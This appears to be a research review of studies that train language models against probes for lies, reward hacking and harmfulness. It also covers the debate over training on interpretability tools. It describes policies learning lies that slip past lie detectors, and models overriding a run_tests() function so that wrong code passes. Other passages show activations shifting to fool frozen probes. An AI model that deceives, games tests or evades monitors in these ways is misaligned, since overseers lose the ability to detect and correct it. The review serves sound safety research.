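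- a lie that the probe misses: 2
- a true answer: 1
- a lie that the probe catches: −1

The set-up thus rewards lying whenever the probe fails to notice. Cundy and Gleave compared DPO on the prepared answers with reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes its own answers and a reward model trained on the preferences scores them. GPT-4o judged how often the final policies lied. The study describes three of them in detail:

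| Training method | Share of lies the probe catches | Answers that are lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, the outcome changed abruptly. Below a detection rate of about 70–75%, more than 85% of answers were lies. We can check whether this was just the incentive to lie at work. If the probe catches a share *t* of lies, a policy that lies without regard to the probe earns on average

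−1 × *t* + 2 × (1 − *t*) = 2 − 3*t*

*t* must be below one third for this to exceed the 1 that the policy would earn for telling the truth. The policies lied even at detection rates twice that high, so they must have learned to produce lies that the probe misses. The team's measurements support this, since nearly all of those lies escaped the probe used in training.

The strength of the KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70%, a weak penalty (β below 0.05) led to undetected lies about 90% of the time, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. At a detection rate of about 90%, the penalty's strength made much less difference. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a KL penalty protects best against look-alikes that the original policy rarely produces.

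DPO policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, regardless of the strength of the KL penalty. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the lack of exploration. A DPO policy learns from answers that other models wrote in advance, so it gets no feedback on which of its own lies would get past the probe. This explanation seems right, and it also offers a simpler reason why Wehner and Fritz's training probe survived, since their pairs were fixed in advance too. However, the original Llama model already lied in 22% of its answers on this test, often when the background information told it to, so a policy that lies 15% of the time is only a modest improvement.

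Cundy and Gleave, like Prasad and colleagues, took their readings from the original model. One of their trained policies lied 93% of the time. Most of its lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above true answers. With a lower threshold, the probe would have detected more of the lies but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave also plotted readings from the policies' own activations, but did not fit new probes to them.

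A variant without the expert was closer to an ordinary probe penalty, since every flagged answer lost reward, whether or not it was a lie. Most policies were honest at detection rates of 80–90%, but lying increased again above 90%, where the threshold was so low that the probe also flagged many true answers. These results are preliminary, and one policy accounts for much of the increase.

Every policy was trained using a probe on raw activations. The team also built a detector from 1,598 SAE features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". Its AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the probe. At the same false positive rate, the SAE detector would catch fewer lies, and in these experiments a lower detection rate made reinforcement learning more likely to produce evasion. Training against the SAE detector might therefore also lead to evasion, but this is a guess because no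 policy was trained against it.

### Penalising a policy that cheats on tests

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* studies it in Qwen3-4B, mainly on programming problems. According to the prompt, a function called `run_tests()` will check the solution. If the model defines its own function with that name, it replaces the real tests, and an incorrect program can pass.

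In its first experiments, described in a blog post from December 2025, the team fitted a probe to examples of this kind of cheating and subtracted a penalty whenever the probe fired. In each of three runs, at most three of about 51,000 answers were successful hacks. The team tracked the probe's accuracy during training, but didn't separate changes in the answers from changes in the activations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) added a medical chat task and found that the best methods roughly matched training without the loophole.

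The full study used ten runs per method and a more realistic probe, fitted to examples of deception that had nothing to do with the programming task. This time most runs still ended in hacking. The probe caught 51% of hacks in a test set and wrongly flagged about 10% of other answers. A simple calculation suggests that this was too weak from the start. A successful hack earned 3.5, and the penalty was 3. When hacking took off, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and earned 1.55 on average. If the probe flags a share *t* of hacks and *f* of honest attempts, hacking pays less than honesty only when

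3.5 − 3*t* < 1.55 − 3*f*, or *t* − *f* > 0.65

For this probe, *t* − *f* was only 0.41. Cheating would have paid even if the policy had never learned to avoid detection.

The policy did learn to avoid it, though. The team also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. One with 70% accuracy has a *t* − *f* of only 0.40, yet it did at least as well as the real probe. The policy can exploit a probe's mistakes because the probe repeats them on similar answers, but random mistakes have no such pattern.

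### Changes in the text and changes in the activations

This study checked the original probe more thoroughly than the others did. During training, the team ran the policy's answers through both the trained and original models and compared the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. This comparison separates changes in the activations from changes in the text, which the Countdown study didn't do.

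The policies first learned to write hacks that the probe missed even on the original model's activations. The activations shifted later, when hacking was already common, and the same text then scored 0.24 lower on average in the trained model than in the original. The shift was largest at layer 22, where the probe was, smaller at layer 18, and absent at layer 9 and the later layers tested.

The team concludes that a penalty can change the activations without a gradient through the probe. The timing and layer of the shift support this, as does the absence of any shift when they used the probe differently. How this happens is less clear, since reinforcement learning doesn't directly select weights that lower the probe's score on a given answer. Perhaps the activations that lead to harmless-looking text become more common in general, including when the policy writes a hack.

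Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but tended to cause larger shifts in the activations. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's reading and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that avoided the penalty, such as a function that just returns its input. Removing flagged answers from the update instead of penalising them, which the team calls screening, prevented any shift in the activations, but some policies still learned to write hacks that the probe missed.

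Screening can fail even with a perfect detector. When the team removed every successful hack using the true labels, 4 of 10 runs still learned to hack. Their definition of a hack was too narrow, because it left out answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem. Those answers stayed in training, and the policy learned from them to replace the tests.

On two other tasks, the team combined screening with a lower threshold and easier problems. This reduced sycophantic answers to medical questions by 22 percentage points, to about the level seen when training without the loophole. Invented facts in biographies fell by only 9 points, and the probe caught just 30% of the biographies that counted as hacks. An earlier abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reported that hacking fell from 70–100% to zero. The November 2026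 version reports only that some methods reduced it to its level before training.

One run shows that a probe can become more accurate on a well-behaved policy's answers while missing more hacks from other models. The team set the threshold so low that the probe initially flagged about 60% of the policy's answers. These were all false alarms, because the policy never learned to hack. By the end of training, the probe flagged almost none of the policy's answers, but the share of hacks it caught in a fixed set from other models had dropped from 89% to 48%. The team doesn't report the AUROC, so the probe may still have ranked hacks above other answers and needed only a new threshold.

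Fel and colleagues compared several ways of applying a penalty to Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown puzzles. Every ten updates, they fitted a new probe to the policy's activations on the same set of texts and compared its direction with the original probe's. The direction changed least when the reading came from a frozen copy, or from the policy without a gradient through the probe. The version with a gradient also used a larger penalty setting (λ = 1 instead of 0.4), so the gradient may not be the only cause. A changed direction is hard to interpret by itself. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to the same model on different samples, and the probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 although they detected the same thing.

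### A "shortcut" score in the training signal

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave several small models a similar chance to rewrite their tests. They wrote pairs of sentences about other subjects instead of fitting a probe to examples of cheating. One sentence in each pair describes gaming a measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the other describes doing the job properly. The average difference between a model's activations on the two sentences gives a "shortcut" direction. This direction distinguished hacks from other programming answers with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

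Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's shortcut score exceeds the average for its group. The better of their two methods leaves the reward *r* alone if *z* is negative and otherwise changes it to

*r* × (1 − α*S*(*z*))

where *S* is again the logistic function. Wu and Tang say they take the score at the end of the prompt, but every answer to the same prompt would then have the same score, so they presumably mean the end of the answer.

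| Model | Hacking without the penalty | Hacking with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% |

With the penalty, Phi-4-mini also solved 12.0% of the test problems honestly, compared with 1.2% without the penalty and 15.2% when trained without the loophole. These figures come from running the programs, so they don't depend on the direction.

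Wu and Tang describe the method as discounting the reward, but at the strength they chose, α = 2, it can make a hack earn less than a program that runs but fails the tests. Before the penalty, the hack earns 3.5 and the failing program earns 0.5. A hack with a probe score one standard deviation above average earns 0.94 with α = 1 and −1.62 with α = 2. Falling below 0.5 probably explains why hacking in Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2. Because the score is relative, a hack can avoid the penalty if the other answers in its group score higher, which may account for some of the remaining hacking.

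Wu and Tang tested whether reinforcement learning changes the shortcut direction. They recomputed it in models trained with and without the loophole, and its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99. But neither model was trained with the penalty, so their training didn't reward a lower shortcut score. Wu and Tang don't report the same comparison for the penalised models, or how well the direction detects the hacks those models still write.

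## Frozen and refitted probes in direct fine-tuning

Most of the methods so far use a probe to score a finished answer, and training then makes some answers more probable than others. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* instead passes the gradient through the probe into the model's weights, and the probe is the only training signal for harmless or honest answers. The model writes the replies itself, whereas Wehner and Fritz tried something similar on fixed toxic comments, with little effect on behaviour. The paper also compares fixed probes with probes that are repeatedly refitted, and finds that refitting made most of the difference.

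### A loss on the model's own activations

In each training step, the model replies to eight harmful and eight benign requests. The probe reads the activations *h* at every token of every reply and computes a score *z* = *w·h* + *b*, which is positive if the token looks harmful. For *T* tokens, the loss is

(1/*T*) Σ max(0, 1 + *z*(*hₜ*)) + β × KL

A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, a token at −0.5 adds 0.5, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. Once every token scores −1 or below, the probe has no further influence on training.

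Unlike the usual penalty, the KL term compares the trained model with the original on a fixed pool of ordinary instructions and answers. This protects general ability but doesn't directly discourage the model from changing how it replies to harmful requests.

The gradient reaches the weights only through the activations. The model's output changes only as a side effect, because the same activations help determine the next token.

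### Four detectors and three schedules

All the detectors are probes fitted to labelled examples. The simplest is a single linear probe on *h*. A non-linear version first converts *h* into ReLU(*Eh* + *e*), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A penalty during fitting keeps most entries of this vector at or near zero. An SAE's encoder can have the same form, but an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, while the team fitted this probe to tell harmful text from benign text. The vector's entries are therefore not SAE features, and they have no labels of their own.

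The team used each kind of probe singly and in groups, usually of 16. A group flags a token if any of its probes fires. During fitting, no probe should fire on a benign token, but only one needs to fire on a harmful token, so different probes can specialise in different kinds of harm. The team calls such a group a polytope, after the many-sided region of activations where no probe fires.

They tried three schedules:

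- Frozen: the probe never changes.
- Continuously updated: after each update to the model, the probe trains further on the model's new activations, starting from its current weights.
- Retrained: after each update to the model, the team discards the probe and fits a new one from scratch.

Refitting always uses the same labelled texts, which for harmfulness are 750 harmful and 750 benign replies from a public dataset. Only the model's activations on those texts change. Refitting can therefore correct for changes inside the model, but it never trains the probe on new kinds of replies that the model has learned to write.

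To study harmfulness, the team needed models that comply with harmful requests. They used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without the direction responsible for refusals. They trained these models for 50 steps with the probe at layer 19. To study honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for 30 steps with probes at layers 20 to 35.

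### Frozen probes: a new reading and the old behaviour

With frozen probes, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. The measure is StrongREJECT, in which another language model rates from 0 to 1 how much usable harmful content a reply contains. The team then chose the least harmful version of each model that kept at least 95% of its general ability, and tested it on 40 new requests:

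| Training | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The scores are noisy. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 0.35 instead of 0.22 for Llama with a continuously updated linear probe, on the same 40 requests. But the gap between frozen and updated probes is larger than this 0.13 difference in all four columns.

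The team's plots show that the frozen linear probe failed because the activations of harmful and benign replies shifted together during training, towards the safe side of the probe's boundary. Suppose that before training, harmful tokens average 2 on the probe's scale and benign ones average −2. If training lowers both by 4, they average −2 and −6, and the loss is close to zero. The gap between the two groups is still 4, and the model can keep writing the same text.

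The old direction might still have separated harmful replies from benign ones with a lower threshold. The paper reports the probe's average scores during training but not its AUROC, so it's unclear how much of the failure came from the direction and how much from the threshold. In either case, a monitor using the old probe with its original threshold would have stopped flagging harmful replies.

### Updated probes: a change in behaviour

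Refitting the probe prevents this. If the activations for every text shift by 4, refitting moves the probe's boundary by the same amount, and the loss goes back up. To keep the loss low, the model has to produce activations like those of the benign texts in the dataset, and writing something benign may be the easiest way to do that. This would explain why refitting worked, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

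The updated and retrained probes also rotated by up to about 90 degrees from the original direction. The team attributes this to changes in how the model represents harmfulness. Rotation alone is weak evidence of that, because the probes Wehner and Fritz fitted to a single model also pointed in very different directions.

The method compares well with DPO for making a model safer. With 750 pairs of replies, DPO reduced Mistral's harmfulness to 0.15 but Llama's only to 0.52. On Mistral, DPO needed 5,000 pairs to match the balance of safety and general ability that updated probes achieved.

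However, the new behaviour was easy to undo. The team fine-tuned several of the trained Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The model trained with 16 updated probes went from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama chat model went from 0.11 to 0.12. The team suggests, but did not test, that further fine-tuning overrides the small update from probe training.

For honesty, the team used 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark in which a model is asked what it believes and then pressured to say something else. An answer counts as honest if it doesn't contradict the stated belief. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear ones and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. In one prompt, the user demands an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo, while a trained model replied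 that the fossil evidence is overwhelming.

These gains are probably slightly inflated, because the team measured them on the same 100 prompts it used to choose the best of up to 30 versions of each model. With a standard error of 0.05 per score, the best-scoring of 30 equally honest versions would look about 0.10 better than average if their errors were independent. Even the smallest gain, 0.16, is larger than that. The harmfulness table doesn't have this problem, because the team chose those versions using different requests from the ones it tested them on.

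### Changed topics and broken text

The models trained on harmfulness rarely learned to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies from the chosen versions with updated probes. When asked how to make a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies looked like compliance but were unusable, such as a program that relied on functions that don't exist. Many replies, particularly from Mistral, were broken text, including one that began as a list and continued as a string of numbers.

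A broken reply gets a very low harmfulness score, so a score of 0.01 doesn't mean that the model handled the request well. The loss only penalises activations that look harmful and provides no example of a good reply. A fajita recipe and a string of numbers are both correctly labelled "not harmful". The feature kept its meaning here in a limited sense, but a developer who wanted polite refusals would have needed another training signal.

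The same behavior could affect harmless requests that sound dangerous. The team tested 250 of these and found that the models refused at most 6%. But these models hardly ever refuse even harmful requests, so a test that counts refusals could miss a model that changes the subject instead. Scores on general benchmarks held up, so responses to ordinary requests seem to have been fine. In the honesty experiments, the team saw no broken text or changes of topic.

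### What new probes could still find

To find out whether the concepts were still detectable, the team fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured their AUROC on 250 held-out texts of each kind. The original Mistral scored 0.88 and the original Llama 0.89. After training on harmfulness, the scores were:

| Training | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, 16 non-linear probes |
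|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Retrained | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

New probes for dishonesty scored 0.98 or 0.99 on the trained Qwen models, compared with 0.99 originally. Newly fitted toxicity probes also worked in Wehner and Fritz's experiments.

In the frozen runs, the original probe failed, but a new linear probe worked about as well as it would have on the original model. Training against 16 non-linear probes lowered the new probes' AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04. Each AUROC has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so any one of these drops could be noise, but AUROC fell in all six cases. The six results aren't independent, because the runs share two starting models and the same test texts.

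Each figure comes from the layer with the best result, so it shows that the concept is still readable somewhere in the model, but not necessarily where the original probe was. The paper's layer-by-layer results are reassuring because scores are high at nearly every layer, although some later layers became harder to read in the retrained runs.

These texts also came from the same source as the ones used for fitting, so the team checked four kinds of data, with 100 texts per class. On one kind, which was independent of both training and evaluation, new probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 for harmfulness and at least 0.99 for dishonesty. The largest drop on any of the four kinds was from 0.97 to 0.91, for Mistral trained with non-linear probes.

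The exception was MASK, where a probe fitted to the original Qwen model had an AUROC of only 0.73, and training lowered it to between 0.69 and 0.72. These probes were therefore never good at detecting dishonesty on the benchmark where honesty improved. A separate language model judged the MASK answers, so the measured improvement doesn't depend on the probes, but a developer couldn't rely on the probes to monitor that kind of lie.

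None of these tests used text written by the trained models. This is understandable for the models with updated probes, which produce few harmful replies to test on. But the models trained with frozen probes still comply with harmful requests, so the team could have labelled their replies and run both the old and new probes on them.

In one example in the paper, the team applies a new probe to a trained model's own reply, a dessert recipe written in answer to a request about bombs. The probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", which the team takes as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. But the recipe is harmless, so the probe may only be responding to a word that is common in harmful texts, just as many of the SAE features that Ma and colleagues tested responded to words associated with reasoning. A good AUROC on ordinary examples wouldn't rule that out.

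### The warning against training on interpretability tools

The experiment bears on a dispute, by then more than a year old, about training on interpretability tools. In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers may train on a model's output, but never on the technique they use to examine how the model produced it, because that technique "is how you figure out when the model is misbehaving". Steven Byrnes quotes the argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Models rewarded for evading probes can learn to evade some of them.

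Byrnes agrees with both warnings for language models but defends an exception inspired by the human brain. If a system stores beliefs and desires separately, an interpretability tool could read the beliefs while the resulting reward changes only the desires, so training would have no direct way to distort what the tool reads. Byrnes later added in a correction that if such a system happens to deceive in a way the tool misses, the reward will still reinforce the deception. A frozen copy gives a language model a similar separation and has a similar weakness.

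The main alternative to training on a detector is to keep it as a test. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), Matt MacDermott compares the two approaches to different ways of looking for a French speaker. If you ask people to translate a sentence, the first one to succeed probably speaks French. If you put up a poster in advance offering £1,000,000 for the translation, the first one to succeed may have asked ChatGPT.

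Suppose half of all candidate models are aligned, and a detector passes 90% of those but only 10% of the others. A model that passes then has a 90% chance of being aligned. If training teaches the misaligned models to pass just as often as the aligned ones, passing is no longer evidence of alignment. Training might also make more of the models aligned, which is its purpose, but we could no longer use the detector to check whether it had.

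MacDermott accepts that a weak test achieves little when aligned models are rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, only about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes also selects for evasion, though much more weakly than one who trains on the detector at every step.

### The case for research

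Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that researchers should study how to use a model's internals in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a long review of the dispute, quotes his main points. All alignment training rewards some proxy for good behaviour, such as whether an answer looks good to a judge. Nanda sees no principled reason to accept proxies based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals, and he considers the question an empirical one. Internals might also reveal things that are hard to specify from the output, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

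This is a case for doing experiments, and it doesn't conflict with MacDermott's argument. The difficult question is which tests a developer would have left. The review tentatively favours training on some proxies and reserving others for evaluation. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (July 2026), written after the company Goodfire had reproduced its probe-reward method on a new training platform, takes a similar position. It argues that the real danger is training on every reliable method, which would leave none for monitoring.

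Thomas McGrath had replied for Goodfire in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). He concedes that a model trained directly against a simple probe will learn to fool it, but adds that modest changes, such as reading the reward from a frozen copy of the model, have worked in the company's experiments. He also suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs. Testing happens once per model, so it can use tools that take much more, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length.

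McGrath calls this plan hypothetical and says its main limit is that the tools may all rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, in which case training that defeats one may defeat the others. The non-linear probes offer a little evidence on this, because training against them slightly lowered the AUROC of new linear probes. If that drop is real, damage can spread from one kind of probe to another, though very little did in those runs.

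### Choosing what to learn by label

Goodfire also describes a way to use labelled SAE features in training, which no probe experiment tests. In its example, training on a text in which the model does maths while talking like a pirate would make the model better at maths and more inclined to talk like a pirate. To estimate how much the text would change each feature, the company multiplies the feature's activation at each token by the dot product of the feature's direction and the gradient, then averages over the text. A developer could read the labels and keep the maths while rejecting the pirate talk.

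McGrath writes that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns another way to express the concept. This is the same worry as with probes, applied to SAE features. McGrath gives no measurements, and says that better algorithms exist but doesn't describe them.

The proposal depends heavily on the labels staying accurate. One unsolved problem McGrath lists is how the meaning of a model's components drifts during training, which could make the tools outdated. Even before any drift, labels based on activating text are often a poor guide to what changing a direction will do. A commenter on *goodfire and training on interpretability* also objects that blocking the changes people understand may push learning into parts of the model they don't understand.

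### Does repeated refitting hide a concept?

Some supporters of this research worry more about refitted probes than frozen ones. A model can evade a frozen probe with a simple shift, and a new probe will then probably work. Refitting blocks these simple evasions one after another. If refitting continues long enough, they argue, the model may end up with representations that no linear probe can read.

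The retrained runs test this prediction directly, since the team fitted a new probe after every update. The prediction did not hold. Runs with one linear probe ended with an AUROC at or slightly above the original model's. Runs with 16 non-linear probes lost 0.03 to 0.04 AUROC, only 0.01 more than with frozen probes. The only change in the predicted direction was that later layers became harder to read.

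*Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to...*, a post that rejects a blanket ban on such training, suggests asking whether there is a coherent reason to expect a tool to survive training. In this experiment, the reason is that nothing directly pushes the model to represent harmful and benign texts alike. Each gradient update treats the probe as fixed, so the model isn't rewarded for making the next probe worse. The loss also applies only to the model's own replies, never to the labelled texts used to fit the probe, and the model could lower it by writing different replies instead.

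That reason might not hold in a longer run. Each model trained on at most about 200,000 tokens of its own text (50 steps of 16 replies, each up to 256 tokens). Goodfire reports that its frozen-copy rewards held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a gradient through the probe probably changes the activations more per token, but 50 steps is still short for a process that is supposed to be gradual.

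The result also doesn't carry over easily to SAE features. A refitted probe keeps its label because the same labelled texts define it each time. SAE training uses no labelled texts, so retraining an SAE on the changed model would produce new directions, and someone would have to label them and judge which, if any, was the old feature.
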